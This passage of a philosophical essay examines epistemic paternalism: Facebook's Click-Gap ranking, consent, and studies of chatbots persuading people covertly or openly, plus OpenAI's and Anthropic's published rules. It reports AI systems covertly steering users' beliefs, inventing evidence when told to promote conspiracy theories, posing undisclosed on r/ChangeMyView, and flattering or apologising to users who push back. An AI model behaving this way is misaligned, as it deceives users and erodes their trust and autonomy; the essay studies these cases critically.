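In surveys that Sunstein cites, strong majorities in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Australia support nudges towards healthy habits. He also cites evidence that people want these nudges for themselves, as well as supporting them as policy. When he asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any issue with self-control, 70 percent said they did and 22 percent disagreed. The question began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, "whether large or small", which may have made it easier to agree.

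These results are a poor guide to what people think about their news, because people who eat too much usually know it, while people with a false belief think it is true. If people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, as Pronin found, many will support Click-Gap to protect gullible strangers but see no need for it in their own feeds. A useful survey would ask about both their own feeds and other people's, and tell respondents how often Click-Gap demotes good websites.

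Rosen and Lyons write, without giving figures, that people often tell Facebook they dislike seeing misinformation and clickbait. Nearly everyone dislikes misinformation, but people disagree about which posts count as misinformation and who should decide. At least some people rejected Facebook's policy. NewsBusters, a conservative site, titled its article *Facebook Expands Policy to 'Reduce, Remove, Inform' Censorship*. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* discusses *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which two states and five social media users sued federal officials for allegedly pressing platforms to restrict posts during the Covid-19 pandemic. The plaintiffs complained that this also abridged their right to hear what other people had to say.

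#### Whose approval counts

High overall approval can hide the objections of the people a policy affects most. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users regularly read websites that Click-Gap demotes. If 30 of them approve of it, along with 810 of the other 900, then 84 percent of all users approve, but 70 percent of the people whose reading it changes do not. Most of the approval comes from users whose own reading would stay the same.

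A majority vote can fairly settle many questions, perhaps including how a shared feed should work. A fair vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but that doesn't mean they consent to it. A defence of Click-Gap based on consent therefore has to count the 70 users as having refused.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users. A note appears on a post only if users who tend to disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Rosen and Lyons had already described a similar plan, which Facebook had been exploring since 2017, for users to point to journalism that supported or contradicted a claim.

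The rule gives a minority some protection, because a majority can't attach a note by itself. But a false claim may go without a note because one side believes it. Users can also agree that a particular note is helpful without agreeing to the system. Meta used fact-checkers for about eight years and then dropped them, but neither decision showed whether users approved of fact-checking. The company had changed its view of what was acceptable, and it made both decisions for everyone.

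### Approval that the change itself produces

Perhaps users could approve afterwards. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that consent given after an act can sometimes justify it. Like Husak, Chwang thinks that being glad afterwards isn't enough. If a prankster throws a woman's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into the bag, she may be glad of the prank and still demand payment for the bag. For Chwang, consenting means not minding the act, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation.

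So a company that changes users' feeds without telling them should ask whether they mind that, not whether they are happy with the new feed. Even if they say they don't mind, it is unclear what they would be giving up, because nobody knows what would compensate a person for a year of altered news. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, doubts that a single theory can cover every kind of consent. Rules that suit damaged property may not suit beliefs.

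Chwang replies to objections to subsequent consent by arguing that they apply equally to consent given in advance, or don't apply at all. For example, people may remember the past too fondly, but they can be just as unrealistic about the future. One of the objections Chwang takes most seriously is that subsequent consent would permit mind control, since a controlled person could be made to approve. The same strategy suggests the reply that consent produced by mind control is worthless whether it comes before or after. This reply may defend subsequent consent in general, but it doesn't help Facebook much, because a feed, like Ruth's filter, can help produce users' approval of it.

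Sunstein illustrates the problem with Mary, who approves of whichever health insurance plan her employer enrols her in. If it is a cheap basic plan, she prefers that and has no wish to switch. If it is an expensive comprehensive plan, she prefers that one. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses nudges that lead to experiences which change a person's values, so that she approves afterwards only because her values changed. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, opens with a warning from the philosopher John Rawls that paternalism must not permit "assaults on one's convictions" just because they may secure consent later.

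Sunstein suggests asking directly which plan would be better for Mary. The equivalent for a news feed is to ask which version makes people's beliefs more accurate. That is a sensible question, but choosing a feed this way relies on the truth-based defence again, and users' approval no longer affects the choice.

#### How much approval proves

Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a year 90 percent of users approve of a filter that removes falsehoods, and 85 percent approve of one that removes inconvenient truths. If someone thinks a filter is equally likely to be either kind, learning that a randomly chosen user approves should raise her credence that it removes falsehoods only from 0.50 to about 0.51 (0.90 ÷ 1.75).

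Suppose the company first tells users how the filter works, how often it makes mistakes, what the company gains from it and which posts it kept from them. If 70 percent still approve of the good filter but only 20 percent approve of the bad one, someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the filter is good should raise it to 0.78 (0.70 ÷ 0.90) on learning that a randomly chosen user approves. Fewer users approve after disclosure, but their approval is much better evidence that the filter is good.

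Facebook announced Click-Gap publicly, which is better than secrecy, but a user who read the announcement would not have learned which links Click-Gap had moved in her own feed. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* called for the company to reveal more about its ranking. But publishers could use a detailed account of Click-Gap to evade it, for instance by getting other websites to link to theirs.

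If a year of filtered news has changed whom a person believes, even full disclosure comes too late. A company could check for this by recruiting volunteers, which Facebook failed to do in 2012, and dividing them at random into three groups. One would keep its ordinary feed, one would get Click-Gap, and one would get a feed that demoted websites at random. Afterwards the company would explain everything to all three groups and ask whether they wanted Click-Gap from then on.

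If people who had never had Click-Gap wanted it about as often as those who had, using it could not explain their approval. If users of Click-Gap were much keener, they might have learned that it was harmless, or it might have shaped their opinions. The third group would help to distinguish these two explanations. If that group were just as keen to keep its random demotions, people would probably be approving of whatever they were used to. The experiment would still measure only the opinions of volunteers, and people who distrust Facebook are unlikely to volunteer.

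### The people whose posts disappear from view

Demoting a post may improve its readers' beliefs, but it disadvantages its writer. In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson discuss speakers who silence themselves, an idea they take from the philosopher Kristie Dotson. Her example is women of colour who don't talk about domestic violence because listeners may take it to confirm a stereotype of violent Black men. Joly Chock and Matheson argue that such a woman is protecting her listeners from a false belief, and that her silence is a clear case of permissible epistemic paternalism.

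They think it meets both of Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions. Her listeners have already shown that they would misunderstand her, and her moral reasons favour silence too, since the stereotype harms her community. The second claim is doubtful, because a woman who keeps quiet about violence may lose the chance of help, which is a moral reason to speak. In any case, she is permitted to stay silent and is still the victim of an injustice, since her listeners' harmful ignorance pressures her into silence.

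A platform can't use this argument to justify silencing other people. The woman decides for herself whether to speak, and she has seen how these listeners respond. Facebook decides for the writer, and its ranking system has no comparable information about each reader.

Castro and colleagues reply that people who publish fake news can still post it and have no weighty interest in misleading others. This reply is convincing for the Internet Research Agency but not for the 45 good websites in the invented example. Those websites lose readers without having done anything wrong, and the loss can't be justified to them as being for their own good. A small newspaper for an immigrant community might suffer repeatedly if its readers find it mainly through Facebook and few other websites link to it. Facebook let people appeal when it removed a post, and a demoted website has a similar claim to be told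 and to challenge the decision.

Some changes to a platform could improve readers' beliefs by letting more people speak. Rubel and colleagues discuss Reddit message boards for men who blame women for their lack of romantic success. Moderators of one board reportedly banned women "on sight". Rubel and colleagues propose that Reddit limit moderators' power to ban people for belonging to a protected group, and let people appeal such bans. Moderators would lose only some of their freedom to silence others. The men on the board might still dislike the change, but they could argue with the women about it.

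## Chatbots that set out to change beliefs: open and covert persuasion

Click-Gap could only change which links people came across. A chatbot can argue with each user about her own reasons, either openly or while seeming only to answer her questions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If someone agrees to argue with a chatbot, nobody is acting paternalistically towards her. If the operator hides that the chatbot is meant to correct her beliefs, she can't consent to the correction, and she may give the chatbot's arguments more weight than she would if she knew its purpose.

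### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a chatbot. The participants' belief in the theory fell unusually far and was still lower two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that counterevidence could not do this, because believers reinterpret it to fit the theory.

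These conversations were partly covert. The researchers told participants that they would talk to a neutral AI, but instructed the chatbot to "very effectively persuade" people to stop believing the theory (quoted in Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*).

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether the apparent neutrality mattered. They had 1,290 people rate their confidence in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

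| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its messages short | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or arguments clearly differed from the original. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so disclosure might have made the chatbot moderately less persuasive without this showing in the results. In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8 points.

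These results show movement towards the truth as long as the theories are false, and nearly all of them probably were. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used an AI system to check the theories that people named in similar experiments. It rated 91 percent as false and 2 percent as true. When belief in a false theory falls from 80.5 to 69.6, credence in the true answer rises from 0.195 to 0.304 on Goldman's measure. That is a real gain, though most believers still thought the theory more likely true than false. A chatbot told to argue against every theory would make beliefs about the few true ones less accurate.

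Theories about recent events are harder to assess. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes chatbots that lowered belief in such theories before much corrective evidence existed. People who had discussed theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were also less receptive to theories about the second. This spillover helps if the later theories are false, but someone who has become more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general will also be slower to believe a true one.

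### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) directly compared covert and open persuasion. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

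Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

In the experiment, the covert chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy, while the open conversation was entirely about it, so much of the difference may come from how much argument each group received. The experiment therefore doesn't show that concealment makes an argument weaker. But an operator deciding whether to steer people covertly needs to know the effect in ordinary use, which was very small.

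Both figures measure only how much participants' views changed. The chatbot argued against whatever view a person already held, so if some participants were right about the policy and others wrong, it pushed those who were right away from the truth and the others towards it. A paternalist would first have to decide which participants needed correcting.

### Persuasive chatbots and accurate ones

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

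The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers at changing opinions and at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment fell by the same proportion, it would shrink from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.05, not far above the 0.034 from covert argument. The covert effect might fade too, but an operator could keep renewing it without asking for anyone's time.

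None of this shows that the AI systems improved anyone's beliefs. Agreement with a policy depends partly on values, and the researchers assigned the position that each system defended. They also found that persuasiveness depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

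When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. This complicates Simon's distinction. People are free to inspect the reasons a chatbot gives them, but hardly anyone can check 37 claims in about 15 minutes.

#### Does more persuasion mean less truth?

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than static messages written by the same models. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the chatbots that gave the most information were the most persuasive but also made the most inaccurate claims. A developer who trains or instructs a chatbot only to be persuasive may therefore make it less truthful.

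But more persuasive models are not always less accurate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. In one experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told Claude and Grok to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. The fact-checking system rated 41 percent of Claude's claims and 82 percent of Grok's as false, yet Claude raised belief in the theories at least as much as Grok did.

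Costello, Pelrine and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. They recruited people who were unsure about a theory and instructed a chatbot to argue either for it or against it. An ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when it argued in favour, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Sometimes it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote.

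Suppose that some operators use the chatbot to argue against false theories and others use it to promote them. Without this instruction, people's beliefs improve on average only if at least 48 percent of the conversations argue against the theory (11.9 ÷ 24.8). With it, 29 percent is enough (4.6 ÷ 15.6). However, the instruction can help only where the model can distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and an operator who wants to mislead people can leave it out.

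Accurate claims can mislead too. Under the accuracy instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations in favour of a theory raised belief by about 5 points. The chatbot could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, much as Mustard told Peacock only true things about the murder, and checking each sentence would not reveal the omissions.

Users' approval was poor evidence that the conversation had improved their beliefs. People who talked to the misleading GPT-4o gave its arguments higher ratings for strength, and reported getting more new information, than people who heard the case against their theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, lowering belief in the theory to about 3 points below where it had started.

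Persuasive power alone therefore doesn't support the truth-based defence. A persuasive chatbot makes beliefs more accurate only if its operator has chosen the right side and the facts it selects don't mislead people about other questions. Otherwise its persuasiveness makes the operator's mistakes more harmful.

### What concealment adds

Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition requires even an operator who is right to show that covert persuasion does better than the alternatives, the most obvious of which is arguing openly. For conspiracy theories, disclosing the chatbot's aim reduced its estimated effect by only about 2 points, which could be chance. A chatbot that tried only to inform people did as well as one that tried to persuade them. In the eight-week experiment, covert argument had about a twentieth of the effect of one open conversation. On this evidence, concealment does little,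 if anything, to make beliefs more accurate, and it takes away people's chance to refuse.

Disclosure reduces persuasion more in some settings. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed British policies with a chatbot that presented itself as part of a campaign. Some of them saw its actual instructions beforehand, including one to hide its goal, and it persuaded them less. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also finds that brief preparation makes people harder to persuade. Perhaps disclosure matters less for conspiracy theories because believers are responding to specific evidence. The wording may also matter, since learning that a chatbot has orders to deceive you is more alarming than learning that it will disagree with you.

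A defender of covert persuasion could find more support in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In this experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. It corrected them less effectively if they had first read that it was biased against their political party, so the message left their beliefs less accurate than they would otherwise have been. But the message accused ChatGPT of bias, and an operator can disclose a chatbot's aim without doing that.

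The fall in persuasion also matters for consent. If people give an argument less weight once they know its purpose, then concealing the purpose leads them to weigh the argument in a way they would reject if they knew. They might be wrong to discount a good argument, but the operator can't claim that they would have consented. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives another reason not to presume consent. It asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine campaigns contacting them, and found that they thought worse of attempts to persuade them and of the use of AI.

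### The people who never start the conversation

Defenders of covert persuasion can reply that an open conversation helps only those who take part. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports Rand's view that it is hard to get people to engage with even a very persuasive chatbot. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, conversations of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, but these people had already joined a study. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

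At that rate, covert persuasion could change more minds. If 73 people have an open conversation and 21 percent of them change their answer as a result, that is about 15 people. If all 8,000 use a covertly persuasive chatbot and 1 percent change theirs, that is 80. Open persuasion would change more minds only if more than about 5 percent of people took part. The comparison is rough, because it combines different studies and a 1-point effect is hard to measure precisely. Among 100 million users, though, a 1 percent effect would change the answers of a million people.

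By the same arithmetic, if the operator is wrong about the policy, the chatbot moves a million people away from the truth. Human persuaders also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one, so other people can correct them. When a single company's chatbot covertly steers everyone in the same direction, its users don't know there is anything to correct.

The defender also overlooks a middle course, in which the chatbot waits until a user mentions the policy, then says that there is a good case against her view and asks whether she would like to hear it. People who raise a subject themselves seem much more likely to accept than people a campaign approaches without warning. If more than about 5 percent accepted and the conversations worked as well as the one in the experiment, the offer would change more minds than covert argument, and everyone could decline. Nobody seems to have tested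 this, and anyone who wants to persuade users covertly should have to test it first.

A different reply is that every chatbot influences people, so covert persuasion only replaces one influence with another. This resembles the argument that a news feed has to have some order. But *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side clearly moved opinion, while the same models answering normally had no detectable effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary conversations changed political views, so normal answers are not always harmless. Still, unintended influence is a reason to look for bias and reduce it, and doesn't give an operator permission to add more.

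It is also unclear how well the laboratory results predict persuasion outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of the effects we would expect if campaigns and intelligence agencies already had such a powerful tool. That is reassuring about misuse, but it also weakens the paternalist's case for using chatbots to correct the beliefs of a whole population.

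### Resistance, privacy and consent

Wardle and colleagues raise ethical questions about using chatbots against conspiracy beliefs, even when the chatbot's purpose is open. In transcripts of the 2024 conversations, they found participants who became angry, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Others dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources. Wardle and colleagues worry that such a conversation could strengthen a person's belief, or make her distrust every chatbot from then on.

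Some people could have become more convinced even though the average fell by 11 points. That matters if an interference must benefit everyone to be justified, which is Ahlstrom-Vij's condition. Researchers could follow up the people who resisted to see whether their beliefs hardened and whether they stopped asking chatbots about other subjects.

Privacy is another concern, because people explain a belief by describing their health, their politics and things that have happened to them. Researchers often publish transcripts so that others can check their work, but someone who agrees to discuss a belief with a chatbot hasn't necessarily agreed to let strangers read the discussion. The details may identify her even without her name. In the 2024 study, the researchers removed personal information, but Wardle and colleagues note that this isn't standard practice.

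Wardle and colleagues also want an independent board to help judge whether trying to persuade people on particular topics is ethical. In the conspiracy experiments, participants chose the theory, but the researchers decided what counted as a conspiracy theory and which side the chatbot would argue. A board could question those decisions before anyone used the chatbot on the public, though the board's approval would not amount to consent from the people the chatbot talks to.

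Researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. They stopped after an ethical backlash, and Reddit later let the forum's moderators release the comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?*. The forum's members had in one sense consented to persuasion, but only from one another and under the forum's rules, which the experiment broke. The researchers could have asked for volunteers willing to debate an AI. If the results on conspiracy theories carry over, telling people they were debating an AI would have done little to reduce the persuasive effect.

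## What AI companies tell their assistants about influencing beliefs

The members of r/ChangeMyView could appeal to their own rules when they discovered the AI accounts, but people who use ChatGPT or Claude depend on rules that a company wrote for its own product. OpenAI (2025) publishes the Model Spec, a long description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version states a wish to "avoid being paternalistic", but also covers many choices that affect what users believe.

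An assistant may be acting paternalistically when it leaves something out, sounds more certain than it should, or tries to change a belief the user didn't ask about. The user sees only the finished answer, so she can seldom tell when this has happened. Answering a question accurately isn't interference, because the user asked.

### Facts, disputed questions and omissions

OpenAI tells its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the models should generally describe the laws and the range of views without taking a side, but they should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. A model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it but should not "try to persuade the user". If a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "Change my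 mind", the model should argue against that view, because the user asked it to. The ban on unrequested persuasion may not make users' beliefs much less accurate, since chatbots that only informed people about conspiracy theories changed their beliefs as much as chatbots that tried to persuade them.

The company also ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Goldman's measure gives the same order if users believe what they are told. But it also favors answers that sound more confident than the model's accuracy warrants. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a user's credence in its answer is 0.95 if it sounds certain and 0.7 if it hedges. Her average credence in the truth is 0.68 after the confident answer (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05) and 0.58 after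 the hedged one.

OpenAI tells its models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does, which rules out the bluff. A defender of the truth-based view could also reject the bluff by choosing a measure that penalises large errors more heavily. If we square the distance between the user's credence and the truth, the average error is 0.27 after the bluff and 0.21 after the hedge. John's shepherd, who shouts about a pack of wolves after seeing a single wolf, would break OpenAI's rule whichever measure we use.

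When a question has several perspectives, models should give each space according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards conflict when much of the public rejects what experts hold. If 40 percent of the public and 3 percent of specialists accept a claim, it might deserve nearly half the answer or a single sentence, depending on whose acceptance counts. The instruction on factual questions favours the specialists, but many political questions mix facts with values, and people disagree about which parts are factual.

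OpenAI's rules on omission are stricter than John's or Lepoutre's. OpenAI counts it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, and lists selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics among the ways to steer someone. A model breaks the rules if it answers a question about Tiananmen Square by describing its cultural importance without mentioning the massacre. It also breaks them if it comforts a man who cheated on his girlfriend with the assurance that she will forgive him. Bullock argued that anyone who defends interference by its benefits must sometimes accept helpful lies, which OpenAI prohibits by default.

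However, the rule on omission works only if the model recognises what would matter to the user. Mustard, who didn't recognise what would matter to Peacock, could have followed the rule sincerely and still misled her. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking what the user wants the information for.

One exception, which users can't detect, is that the model may answer as though it lacked the information if someone asks leading questions to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon. This protects other people, so it isn't epistemic paternalism, but it shows that a company can have good reasons to permit concealment.

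### Whose consent the rules require

OpenAI compares its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions. The Model Spec explains the ban on steering by calling opinion formation a core part of "human autonomy and personal identity". Enoch would recognise both of his concerns, having the final say and living by one's own commitments, in that explanation.

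Under the same document's consent test, a model must not covertly pursue goals that materially affect its answers "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level" unless explicitly instructed to do so. The consent need not come from the user. OpenAI gives its own fixed rules the highest authority, followed by its other instructions, then those of developers (businesses that build products on its models), then those of users. Honesty and objectivity are defaults that a developer can explicitly override.

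In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction, and adds that its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception. It says elsewhere that it will not allow its models to be used for manipulation. These policies may stop a developer who wants to change users' beliefs covertly, but the consent test doesn't, because the developer can consent to its own plan.

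People who use ChatGPT itself have more protection. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through its own hidden instructions. It also says a model should change its factual stance only on an explicit instruction, because a user who wants a one-sided answer then has to ask for it and so knows what she is getting.

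A stricter test is whether the user would object if she learned how the assistant was influencing her. This test still relies on hypothetical consent, but it avoids much of the idealisation problem. The health ministry had to imagine a Ruth who shared its opinion of the measles vaccine. Under this test, the imagined Ruth keeps her present beliefs and learns only that a filter has been hiding stories from her. She would probably object, and nobody needs to settle who is right about vaccines to predict that. A company could also check its predictions by telling some users about a practice and recording whether they object.

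The test needs a limit, because Ruth might also object to hearing about any trial that contradicts her. An assistant that avoided everything she disliked would become a flatterer. So the test should count only her objections to the method of influence, such as hiding evidence or exploiting her fears, and not her objections to the conclusion. If an assistant openly shows her a trial, she may dislike the result, but she can still weigh it herself.

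#### Judgement in place of rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants its models to have. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, because judgement can adapt to situations that no rule anticipated. It uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation combined with practical wisdom, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

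This resembles Croce's standard for interferers and has the same weakness, since an overconfident adviser will think it meets the standard. Relying on judgement also makes consent harder, because a user can more easily agree to a rule than to whatever a system will later judge best. Anthropic concedes that judgement makes conduct somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate. It recommends clear rules where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

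Covert influence on beliefs seems to meet all of these conditions. A hidden mistake can reach millions of people, and governments and advertisers would have strong reasons to argue for exceptions. It therefore makes sense to forbid covert influence by rule, but to let the assistant judge how to break bad news to a frightened patient.

### What models do when users disagree

Published rules describe how a company intends its models to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach a model something the company never wanted. One of the rules is that the facts in an answer should not change to suit the user's opinion. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in a situation that could lead them to break this rule.

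The researchers used 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. After each answer, they sent a stock objection, ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Some objections disputed the claim, while others questioned the model's evidence, its competence or its right to give advice. An AI system then classified the 32,340 replies.

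| What the model did with its original claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Softened it | 18.4% |
| Dropped it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with another | 1.5% |

The models gave way much more in tone than in substance. They validated the user in 85 percent of replies, such as by praising or agreeing with them, and openly pushed back in only 2.3 percent. About a third of replies contained an apology, and nearly 59 percent of those, or roughly one reply in five overall, kept the original claim. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake such an apology for a correction. A user could then end up with a less accurate belief even though the model never changed its claim.

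Keeping the claim was usually right on factual questions, because about 96 percent of the first answers were correct and the objections contained no new evidence. But real users don't object at random. Suppose they object to 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones (these figures are invented). Out of 100 answers, they would object to 3.2 wrong ones and 9.6 right ones, so the model would be right in three-quarters of the disputes. It would have reason to check its answer, but not to give in. On subjects where much of the public rejects the experts' view, users might object to 40 percent of right answers. The model would then be right in 92 percent of disputes, and an objection alone would be only weak evidence of an error.

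Alnasser and colleagues found large differences between models. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 percent, but more capable models were not consistently firmer. Anthropic's models also differed from each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became firmer than usual when users disputed a fact. A user who has read a company's principles therefore can't be sure how a particular model will respond.

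When users challenged advice, the models often referred them to someone else, such as a doctor or a lawyer. They did so in 57 percent of replies about health and 49 percent about law, but only about 14 percent about politics, where there is no obvious profession to consult. A referral leaves the decision with the user. It is less helpful if she distrusts doctors, in which case she might do better with evidence she can check. Only 12 percent of all replies offered evidence from a named source.

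The researchers made only one objection per conversation, so the results don't show what happens when a user keeps pressing. They also tested the models without the web search and hidden instructions that a commercial product may add. People who classified a sample of replies agreed only 69 percent of the time on what had happened to the claim, and most of their disagreements were about how far a model had softened it.

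### Making users think harder

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google and Google DeepMind, want assistants to do more than answer honestly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* concerns AI systems that pursue knowledge with little human supervision and influence what information people encounter. To deserve trust, such a system would have to show that it is competent in its subject, present its reasoning so that others could prove it wrong, be truthful, and admit the limits of its knowledge.

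Marchal and colleagues add that a system should serve people's own epistemic goals, which can conflict. A student may want to finish an essay tonight and also to learn to write. Marchal and colleagues suggest giving weight to the longer-term goal. The assistant might, "if the user so wishes", ask the student what she thinks of the structure of her notes instead of offering to turn them into an essay.

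That last condition matters because an assistant that asks the question when the student doesn't want it is no longer helping her as she asked. It is holding back help to improve her as a thinker, much like Croce's teacher who withholds the tools for solving a geometry problem. Marchal and colleagues recognise the tension with paternalism. They ask how much "friction" is good for people and when upholding such standards is justified, but leave both questions open.

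Until there is better evidence, the truth-based defence gives an assistant little justification for imposing friction on people who decline it. Ahlstrom-Vij would require strong evidence that unwanted friction makes people better off than the alternatives do, but Marchal and colleagues point out that the loss of thinking skills may take years to appear and that nobody has a settled way to measure a society's epistemic health.

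They also discuss a user who wants to explore the flat-Earth theory. A full and non-judgemental account would satisfy his curiosity but might make the theory look respectable. They suggest that the assistant should add the wider context by default and leave the user in control. He could not remove some limits, such as a refusal to produce content that incites violence or poses a clear and immediate risk to public health. Those limits protect other people, so they need no paternalistic defence. The added context is at most a slight interference, since he can skip it.

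### What users have agreed to

A company might say that its users consented to all this by accepting its terms of service. Consent is normally valid only if the person is competent to give it, understands what she is agreeing to and could reasonably refuse. It also covers only what she agreed to, so a patient who consents to knee surgery has not consented to hip surgery.

Terms of service meet these standards poorly. Many people accept them without reading them, and even a careful reader would learn little about how an assistant will summarise a dispute over vaccines. Someone who reads the Model Spec learns more, but mostly about general aims. She could agree that models should emphasise well-supported positions and still object to a particular answer, much as Ruth and her doctor agreed only on the wording of a policy.

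The rules also change after people have agreed to them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The last clarified how a model should treat a question that rests on a false or unsupported premise. In March 2026 the company changed one of its ChatGPT models to give fewer unnecessary caveats. This may well have made the answers more readable, but caveats also affect how confident a reader becomes, and nobody who signed up the year before had agreed to the change. Dworkin would allow people to approve a general policy without approving every measure under it, as long as they know its limits. Unlike a general promise to be helpful, the company's promise about ChatGPT's objectivity sets such a limit.

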